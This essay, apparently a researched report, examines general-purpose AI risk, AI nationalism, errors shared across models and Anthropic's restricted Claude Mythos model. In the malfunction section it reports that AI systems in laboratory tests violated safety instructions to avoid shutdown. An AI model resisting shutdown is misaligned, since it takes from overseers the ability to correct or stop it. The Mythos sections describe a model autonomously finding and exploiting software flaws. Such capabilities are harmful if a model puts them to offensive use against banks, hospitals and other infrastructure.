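# General-purpose AI risk and AI nationalism

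## What general-purpose AI and AI nationalism are

A general-purpose AI model learns from broad data and can do many different tasks, such as translating, programming and answering medical questions. Companies and public bodies build such models into products in almost every sector. AI nationalism is government policy that treats AI capability as a national asset to be built up, protected and kept from rivals. General-purpose AI risk and AI nationalism both follow from the models' generality. A model that can do many things can cause harm in many places at once, and it can also bring economic and military power to the country that controls it.

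### From one training run to many products

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments requested after a 2023 summit, describes how developers make these models in stages. Developers collect and filter enormous amounts of text, images, code or other data. In pre-training, the model predicts pieces of that data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of the connections inside it) to improve the predictions. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal from the data but is not specialised for any particular task.

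The later stages cost much less. In post-training, developers refine the base model, for instance by training it further on radiological images or by rewarding good answers. They then build it into a product with a chat window, content filters, web search and other tools. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with tools like these.

Other companies can do this later work too. A firm that wants a customer-service chatbot can rent access to another firm's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the firm does not need the developer's continued cooperation. A model trained once can therefore support a bank's help desk, a hospital's note-taking tool and a programmer's assistant.

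The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, finds that task-specific AI systems are easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose ones, partly because diagnostic tools fit into existing medical regulation. It gives the example of AI that has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Doctors know what a correct answer looks like, testers can measure how often the system gives it, and a network of clinics was already there to treat the patients it flagged. Testers cannot check a general-purpose model on every task, because nobody can list all the tasks it might be used for.

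The boundary of general-purpose AI is not sharp. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because biologists can adapt it to many problems. But most policy disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### How one model's fault reaches many sectors

A cross-sector risk starts in one model and reaches several parts of the economy or the state. A model's generality creates such risks in four ways: training produces dangerous abilities that nobody intended, products inherit the flaws of the model they are built on, no single overseer sees both the model and its uses, and many users depend on a few suppliers.

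Developers train a model on an objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover much of what it can do only afterwards. Skill at writing and debugging code carries over to finding weaknesses in code. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers have some control over what a model learns. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. It is harder to see how developers could filter out bug-finding and still produce a model that programs well.

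Anyone who adapts a base model also inherits its errors. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak, machine translation has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. If a base model had this flaw, a hospital app and an aid agency's hotline built on it would have it too, and each buyer would have to discover the problem separately. Adaptation can also introduce new faults. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, fine-tuning models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

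The maker of a diagnostic tool can state its purpose, and a health regulator can check the tool against it. A general chatbot has no such purpose, yet one in four chatbot conversations reportedly touches on health or wellness, and the developer cannot foresee which of them will replace a visit to the doctor. The regulator usually knows little about the chatbot's training data or the developer's internal tests. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, even governments' own AI experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some developers narrow this gap in oversight by studying anonymised patterns of use, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor copies that run on other people's machines.

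Dependence on a few suppliers adds a risk even when the model works perfectly. The three largest providers of broad models through APIs reportedly hold over 60% of the global market. An outage or an order to stop service at one of them would disrupt banks, hospitals and ministries on the same day. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, finds that prices in this market have fallen and that competitors have repeatedly contested technological leadership in models. But it also finds that compute (the computing power that trains and runs models), data and skills are highly concentrated. A customer who switches models may still depend on the same few owners of chips and data centres.

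Those owners are based in very few countries. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Most governments therefore depend on a few foreign suppliers.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories according to how the harm comes about.

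Misuse, also called "malicious use", means using a model to do harm through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with humans stepping in only for critical decisions. Capabilities have grown since then. The Panel reported in July 2026 that the best success rate on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

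Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, ranging from invented facts to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, and they report wide disagreement among experts about its likelihood. Five months later, the Panel wrote that AI systems in laboratory settings had violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating. Such laboratory results show that the behaviour is possible but give little indication of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

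Systemic risks, in Bengio and colleagues' sense, result from wide deployment across society and can arise even if each product works as intended. (The EU AI Act gives the term a different, legal meaning, tied to large-scale harm from the most capable models.) The clearest current finding is about employment, which has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others for American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show effects close to zero. The Panel reads this as evidence that institutions shape the technology's effects. That seems plausible, although the American result for young workers in exposed jobs and the Danish result may not be comparable.

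The categories matter for international politics because they give governments different reasons to cooperate. A state acting alone can do a good deal about its own labour market, but much less about an attacker abroad who uses a model from a third country.

### AI nationalism, sovereign AI and industrial policy

The British investor Ian Hogarth coined the term "AI nationalism" in 2018. People often use it loosely for two narrower ideas, sovereign AI and industrial policy. Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build or run AI that no foreign government or company can cut off. Industrial policy is state action to build up a chosen industry through money, purchasing, protection or rules. It sometimes involves backing a national champion, a domestic company that the state treats as its leader in the field.

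A country can build up its own AI without keeping AI from others. India's government, for example, is spending about 1.14 billion US dollars on the IndiaAI Mission, which supports national computing infrastructure and AI tools for the country's many languages. This is industrial policy in support of sovereign AI. Conversely, an export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad, can hold a rival back without building anything at home. AI nationalism in the full sense combines both approaches, and countries differ a lot in how much they rely on each.

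Sovereign AI also comes in degrees. In the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), Samira Gazzane reports that over 60 countries have published an AI strategy but that there is no global agreement on what sovereignty in AI entails. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring sovereignty by dividing the computing capacity a nation itself controls by all the capacity it uses, with a similar ratio for frontier models.

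Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat it as a problem of choice. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data, compute, control over models, and norms (whether AI reflects local languages and values), and combine the scores into a weighted average, *S*. The government then divides a limited budget among the four and chooses a degree of openness *O*, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full participation in international networks, so as to maximise

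*W* = α*S* + (1 − α) *g* ln(1 + *kO*) − λ*pO*.

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty. The middle term is the benefit of openness (foreign talent, shared models, scale), which grows more and more slowly; *g* and *k* set its size and shape. The last term is the cost of exposure to foreign suppliers, where *p* is the cost per unit of openness and λ is the government's sensitivity to that risk. Setting the derivative with respect to *O* to zero gives the best degree of openness:

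*O*\* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*, within the limits 0 and 1.

Isolation is the right choice only if this expression is zero or negative, which means that the harm from exposure outweighs the benefits of even the first small step of openness. Singh and Sengupta conclude that sovereignty calls for managed interdependence. That conclusion rests on the model's assumptions, two of which are weak. Harm from exposure rises smoothly in the model, whereas a real cut-off comes all at once. The model also includes only one government, so no rival reacts to what that government does.

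### Security, gain and the fear of being cut off

Governments pursue these policies from three motives, which usually come mixed.

Security is one reason. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a state defend its power grid or attack someone else's, so a government has reason to want it early and keep it from adversaries. Clancy and Naugle include a rival's reactions, which Singh and Sengupta leave out. In their model, a state sees a rival's growing AI power as a threat and invests more in its own AI, and the rival responds in kind. If this becomes an arms race, each side may also try to degrade the other's data centres, electricity supply or workforce, by means that range from economic pressure to physical attack. The model is a causal diagram with hypothesised curves, and it assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power, so it shows how a race could escalate through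 these reactions but cannot show that one is under way.

Economic gain is a less hostile motive, since countries also benefit when their neighbours grow richer and buy more from them. Governments want higher productivity, jobs and a share of the profits that now go to a few chip, cloud and model companies. The size of the gain is very uncertain. The Panel collected forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to national income 5–7% higher over the same period, with some scenarios far more extreme. Pursuing these gains can still undermine safety if a government keeps its rules light for fear that investment will go elsewhere.

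A country that relies on AI controlled by somebody else may fear being cut off from it. Clancy and Naugle compare such a country to an air force that relies on another nation's airfields. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report recent restrictions of this kind in *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, and OpenAI later limited GPT-5.6 at first to "trusted partners" at the government's request. The government cited national security in the Anthropic case. A foreign hospital or bank that loses a model it relies on faces the same difficulty whatever the reason.

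Sovereign AI that grows out of this fear is defensive. A government that buys chips to keep its tax office running, for example, does not threaten other countries. The World Economic Forum article calls sovereign AI defensive "by necessity" for most economies, because only a few have the surplus capital or technical capability to gain influence by spreading their own AI abroad.

Defensive policies that protect a country from foreign pressure can still make dangerous AI capabilities harder for everyone to contain. Open-weight models are attractive to a country that fears losing access to foreign AI, because it can keep sensitive data at home and the producer cannot revoke access. But the producer also cannot withdraw a dangerous model or monitor it for misuse, and users can remove its safeguards.

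### What national competition does to safety coordination

Safety coordination is joint action by states or companies on AI risk, such as shared tests, incident reports, common limits or an agreed slowdown. The usual worry is that national competition weakens it. Bengio and colleagues explain that safety measures can slow domestic development, and that a government is less willing to accept the delay if it believes other countries are not accepting it too. Shared standards could remove that reason for reluctance, but they constrain national sovereignty, leave less room to experiment with different rules and can take years to negotiate.

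Nationalist policies do not necessarily do damage. Subsidies for a model that works in the national language, for example, may not affect whether two governments exchange incident reports. Some policies could even help. The Panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A state that builds up its own engineers, computing power and safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour) can contribute to joint tests and check what others tell it. It must still decide whether to share what it learns, and national rivalry may discourage it from doing so.

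National competition may weaken safety coordination, leave it unaffected, or help it, and which of these happens in a given case is an empirical question.

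## Experiments on errors that AI models share

When many companies replace their own systems with the same AI model, they tend to make mistakes at the same time, even if they make no more mistakes than before. Researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that all grow the same crop and can lose it to a single disease. Using several models only partly solves the problem, because models from different companies, and even from rival countries, share many errors.

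### Ten banks and one model

Suppose that ten banks face the same problems, such as new types of fraud, and each uses an AI system that gets 2% of them wrong. On average, 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 banks get a given problem wrong, whether they use ten separate systems or share one. But if they share one, they are more likely to fail on the same problems.

If the systems err independently, the chance that exactly *k* banks fail on a case is C(10, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* banks out of ten. Summing this for *k* = 5 to 10 gives the chance that five or more banks fail, about 7 in 10 million. With one shared system, all ten fail on the same 2% of cases. The middle column of the table assumes that half of each system's errors have a common cause, such as the same training data.

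| | Independent systems | Half of errors shared | One shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that fail | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| At least one bank fails | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| Five or more banks fail | 7 in 10 million | 1% | 2% |
| All ten banks fail | 1 in 100 quadrillion | 1% | 2% |

Sharing errors has an advantage, since 98% of cases then pass without a failure at any bank. It adds no harm if each failure does the same harm regardless of what happens at the other banks. But a customer whose bank wrongly blocks a payment can usually pay from another account, unless every bank blocks it. The middle column shows that ten different brands provide little protection if even half of their errors have a common cause.

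### How a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse

The bank example holds accuracy fixed. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse decisions on average after they all switch to a more accurate algorithm, even without a sudden shock.

In their model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool. Neither can see the candidates' true value, so each relies on an imperfect ranking. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm from a single vendor, which produces the same ranking for both firms if both use it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

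The theorem requires two conditions. When two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the top candidate, the first candidate in a ranking must be better, on average, than the second. The firm that hires second must also get a better candidate, on average, when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

Imagine that the algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the human evaluators and then improves. At the start, the firm that hires second does better with its own evaluator, because the shared list offers it only the second name, while an independent list may have a different first name. Once the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. Somewhere in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two. Write *U*(H) for the expected value of the first hire with a human evaluator, and *U*(AH) and *U*(HH) for the value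 of the second hire with a human evaluator when the first firm used the algorithm or a human. At the point of indifference,

total value with the algorithm = *U*(H) + *U*(AH) < *U*(H) + *U*(HH) = total value with human evaluators.

The inequality is the second condition, that a firm has better candidates left to choose from when its rival is less accurate. If the algorithm is slightly better than at this point, each firm prefers to use it whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither used it.

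The theorem shows that such a level of accuracy always exists, but not that real algorithms are near it. A much more accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. The theorem is best read as a warning that a buyer cannot tell from its own accuracy tests how an algorithm affects everyone together.

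### How often different models make the same mistake

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that a firm that avoids the shared algorithm gets independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether buying a different language model makes errors independent. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. For each pair of models on the leaderboards, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

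When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on Helm, compared with about 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer by 6.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Similar size also predicted agreement. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them.

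Even models that err independently would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that comparing only similar models can also make the correlation seem to disappear, because the analysis can attribute their shared errors to hard questions.

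Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which firms use language models to rank applicants. Firms were worst at identifying and hiring the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. They did best with the latest models from five companies, which were more accurate than a random selection of models, although their errors were more alike. A single shared model had some benefit for applicants, because those it ranked highly received several offers and could choose among them, but applicants whom every firm rejected lost out. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been independent, almost every applicant would have got one.

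Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

If *N* equally good forecasters make errors with correlation ρ between each pair, they are worth *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between copies of the same model was about 0.68, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, so the three together were worth little more than one. The second result probably overstates the models' common faults, because all well-informed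 forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

### Similar wording and shared failure

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with no single right answer, such as one for a metaphor about time. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 responses per model to each request, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was almost as close to the American GPT-4o (0.81) as to Qwen-Max, another Chinese model (0.82).

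Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. They selected pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8, the original study's similarity threshold. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be, so it is unclear how much of the remaining similarity is specific to AI.

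Similarity in meaning between two models' writing is also a poor guide to whether they make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer beyond what chance would predict, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 the maximum. The estimate of chance accounted for how likely the other models were to choose each wrong answer. The score was 0.14 both for the pairs whose writing was most similar in meaning and for the pairs whose writing was least similar.

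A measure based on file compression worked better. Tieman and Markou ran pairs of responses through a compression program, which saves more space when two texts have more patterns in common, and then removed the effect of how often each character occurred. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts, but by a smaller margin than the raw agreement rates in Kim and colleagues' study might suggest. A buyer could use the method to look for models that fail on different cases, although Tieman and Markou did not test whether systems built from such models are more reliable.

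### Regulators' warnings and the outage of September 2026

Regulators have so far written more about dependence on suppliers than about shared errors. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (2025), which advises the G20 economies on risks to the financial system, examined financial institutions' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers. It asked how essential their services are, how concentrated the market is and how easily a customer could switch suppliers. It also listed dependence on outside suppliers and market correlations among the vulnerabilities hardest to monitor, because data are scarce and the systems keep changing. Regulators were still at an "early stage" in tracking these risks, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

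By August 2026 the concern had shifted towards frontier models. In a letter published by the Financial Stability Board (2026), its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers and central bankers about these models' effect on cyber risk and called for resilience among critical outside suppliers. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* reports that Canadian regulators made a similar point, citing the global IT outage of July 2024, which cost about 5.4 billion dollars. A faulty update to widely used security software caused that outage, which did not involve AI models.

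ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, and some Gemini users also reported problems. ChatGPT alone drew more than 340,000 user reports, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme* reports that the failures affected more than 70 countries. Cursor, a programming tool that runs on several companies' models, blamed its failure on Grok and Claude. Users also complained about the learning platform Canvas, the accounting service QuickBooks and the telecoms network Spectrum, according to Elbalad News' *على رأسها ChatGPT وجروك .. عطل مفاجئ يضرب منصات الذكاء الاصطناعي الشهيرة*. The three main AI companies fixed the problems within two to three hours, by ITPro's timeline.

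OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error, and SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to its computing centre in Memphis. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers identified no common cause, so the timing may have been a coincidence. No one has shown that AI models caused the problems at Canvas, QuickBooks or Spectrum either. The clearest case of a fault spreading is Cursor, which was affected even though it uses several suppliers. Switching to a second AI provider does little good when several services fail at once, according to Ticong (2026) in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

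### Would more national models reduce shared failure?

Running a model on its own computers protects a country from foreign outages and from a foreign government's orders, such as the one that led to the withdrawal of two American models in June 2026. It protects the country from shared errors only if the model makes mistakes on different cases than other models do.

A model's country of origin seems to matter little to the errors it makes on general and professional knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them American or Chinese, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The most capable models gave the most similar answers, and they included the Chinese GLM 5.2 and the American Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

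Manrique and colleagues also tried a majority vote of all 15 models. It was right on 84.3% of questions, which was better than the average model (about 75%) but worse than the best one (90.5%). If the models had the same average accuracy but made independent errors, the vote would have been right on about 98%. A few questions were faulty, for instance because they referred to a document that the models did not have, which inflates the agreement between models.

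*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from four American and two Chinese companies on 41 questions about financial documents. The correlation between companies in which questions their models got right was 0.43 under the original grading, but 0.21 under a provisional regrading that accepted correct answers in other wordings. The models still tended to fail on the same questions, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the grading.

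National origin makes more difference on questions of culture and politics. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and Claude, which come from three American suppliers, misjudged the cultural priorities of people in nine countries in nearly identical ways, with a correlation of about 0.97. In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026), Chinese models did better than American ones on traditional Chinese culture. In *CIBuzzBench* (2026), a test of Chinese internet slang, leading American models most often chose English phrases with a similar use but a different meaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen were more prone to translate literally.

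Chinese models can also make errors that other models don't. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of how models describe communities that live across borders, found one type of political error only in DeepSeek and Qwen. But a model's values do not always match the culture of the country that produced it. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), Chinese models matched American culture better than American models did, even when the researchers asked in Chinese.

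Many national models are adapted from existing ones. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) argues that most models from outside the United States and China are adaptations of a few foreign models and keep much of their knowledge, cultural assumptions and hidden flaws. Câmara runs a company that sells an alternative, but Kim and colleagues' finding on shared architectures is consistent with this argument. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how Locai Labs made a sovereign model with added Welsh by further training an existing open-weight model. The company's earlier model used China's Qwen 3. The reuse of foreign components in South Korean national models raises the same issue.

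A home-grown model may also be worse. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested ten models in the languages of six countries and found that in some cases domestic models were much less accurate than foreign ones. It also found safety weaknesses that developers had often overlooked. Suppose that ten countries can either share a system that is wrong on 2% of cases or each use a national system that is wrong on 4%. If the national systems' errors are independent, five or more fail together on only about 2 in 100,000 cases. If all ten systems have half of their errors in common, they all fail together on 2% of cases, as often as with the shared system, and there are twice as many failures overall.

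Diversity still helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models brought less than half of the gain that independent errors would have given, and the result depended heavily on the choice of models. A government that wants protection from shared failure should therefore test which cases a new model gets wrong, because a domestic label is weak evidence that the model's errors are independent.

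### Testing and repairing a shared model

A shared model is easier to test and repair. Ten banks that use the same model can pool their money and test it far more closely than each could test a separate model of its own. When a model runs on its developer's servers, a fix reaches every customer at once. OpenAI, for example, said it fixed the routing error of 3 September within about an hour.

The case for a shared system depends on the alternative. If better testing halves the shared system's error rate to 1%, all ten banks fail together on 1% of cases. Ten separate systems with 2% error rates and half of their errors in common fail together at least as often, and they produce twice as many failures in total. If the separate systems were truly independent, however, the shared system's error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 7 in 10 million to make large joint failures equally rare.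 The experiments indicate that fully independent systems are not available, which strengthens the case for a well-tested shared model, at least for ordinary errors.

The argument is weaker for faults that testers miss or that a repair introduces. The outage of July 2024 began with an update, and any channel that delivers fixes to everyone can also spread a fault. Central repair also does not work for open-weight models, because each government or company that runs a copy must correct it separately.

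A flaw that testers find in one country's model may well exist in another's, particularly if both started from the same open weights. Countries therefore have a reason to exchange test results and incident reports even if each builds its own model. A government that keeps such a flaw secret leaves other countries exposed to it, and if they do the same, it may miss a warning about its own systems.

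## Claude Mythos and the sectors it put at risk

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive use. All the launch partners it named were American. Central banks and regulators in other countries soon asked for access, and the US government gained considerable influence over who got it.

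### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, after the company's first review of whether a model might damage its own systems, which took 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, tests then showed that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability is as useful to an attacker as to someone repairing the software, and Anthropic expected a general release to speed up attacks. Anthropic chose to restrict the model, although its formal safety policy did not require it to.

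Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners in the access programme of the same name, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to 100 million dollars in free use and gave 4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

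Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any, because defenders have to do many of the same things as attackers. Safety therefore depended mostly on choosing trustworthy users. For a general release, Anthropic wanted filters that would stop the most dangerous requests. In June it wrote that it did not have good enough filters and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

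In the announcement, Anthropic also argued that the new abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, and it offered to help American officials assess the risks.

### How skill at programming became a security risk

Anthropic attributes the model's security skills to its general ability to write code and reason. Finding a security flaw takes much the same skills as repairing a program: working out what the code does, noticing where that differs from what its author intended, and testing a change. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, lists the general abilities that matter for cybersecurity in his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, including reasoning, using tools and recovering from errors.

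Reliability matters so much because an intrusion into a company's network takes many steps. Suppose there are 32 steps, a model succeeds at each with the same probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing all 32 is then *p*^32, which is about 3% at 90% reliability per step, 19% at 95%, and 72% at 99%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again. Still, a developer that makes its model slightly more dependable at ordinary programming can unintentionally make it much better at carrying out a complete attack.

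### Why one flaw reaches banks, hospitals and power grids

Anthropic published a few of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. One group was in the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Another flaw went unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video component built into many programs, although automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times. The OpenBSD flaw described earlier was in an operating system often used for firewalls. The maintainers of all three projects have fixed these flaws.

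A bank, a hospital and a power company may all run Linux servers, the same browsers and the same firewalls. A flaw in any of this shared software exposes every organization that runs it until that organization installs the fix. In the experiments on shared errors, the AI models themselves made the mistakes, whereas the danger with Mythos is that a model working as intended can quickly find mistakes, often decades old, in ordinary software.

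Damage can also spread from one sector to another. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026) that attacks on other infrastructure could stop banks from functioning, even if their own systems held. Attackers have long studied published fixes to find the flaws they repair, and Elderson said Mythos cut that work from weeks to hours or less. He told banks to start fixing minor flaws at once instead of leaving them for a later round of repairs, as they often had. This is harder for hospitals and power plants, which often cannot interrupt their systems at short notice.

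### What the tests measured

Anthropic ran three main tests of its own, including Cybench and CyberGym. Cybench is a public set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used in each of ten attempts, so the test is too easy to show how capable the model is. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks involving known software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83% on it, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

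The third test used an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of 50 groups of known crashes, to see whether it could turn a crash into control of the program. Mythos Preview did so very reliably. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. But the test left out some of the browser's protective layers, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

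The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also used two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an attacker must get through in many linked steps. The first, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on the second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial system. However, it got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

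Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and results were still improving at that limit. At the price Anthropic set for Glasswing participants, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on what share of them the model writes.

Some readers found these results less alarming than the announcement. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos Preview did about as well as GPT-5.4 and other rivals on isolated tasks. This is true of the easier tasks, but the model's advantage was in long sequences, where small differences in reliability multiply. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concludes that the model cannot reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. AISI was more cautious because its ranges had no active defenders and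 no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not determine how the model would do against strong defences.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so chance may explain part of the improvement on "The Last Ones". The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

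AISI also estimates the longest task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete with a success rate of at least 80%. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because the collection has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

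Flaws found in real software are better evidence than simulations that the danger was more than publicity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Anthropic benefits from reporting a large number, and attackers could not necessarily exploit every severe flaw. But Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that large American banks with access to the model were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found, and banks have little reason to spend money on problems that aren't real.

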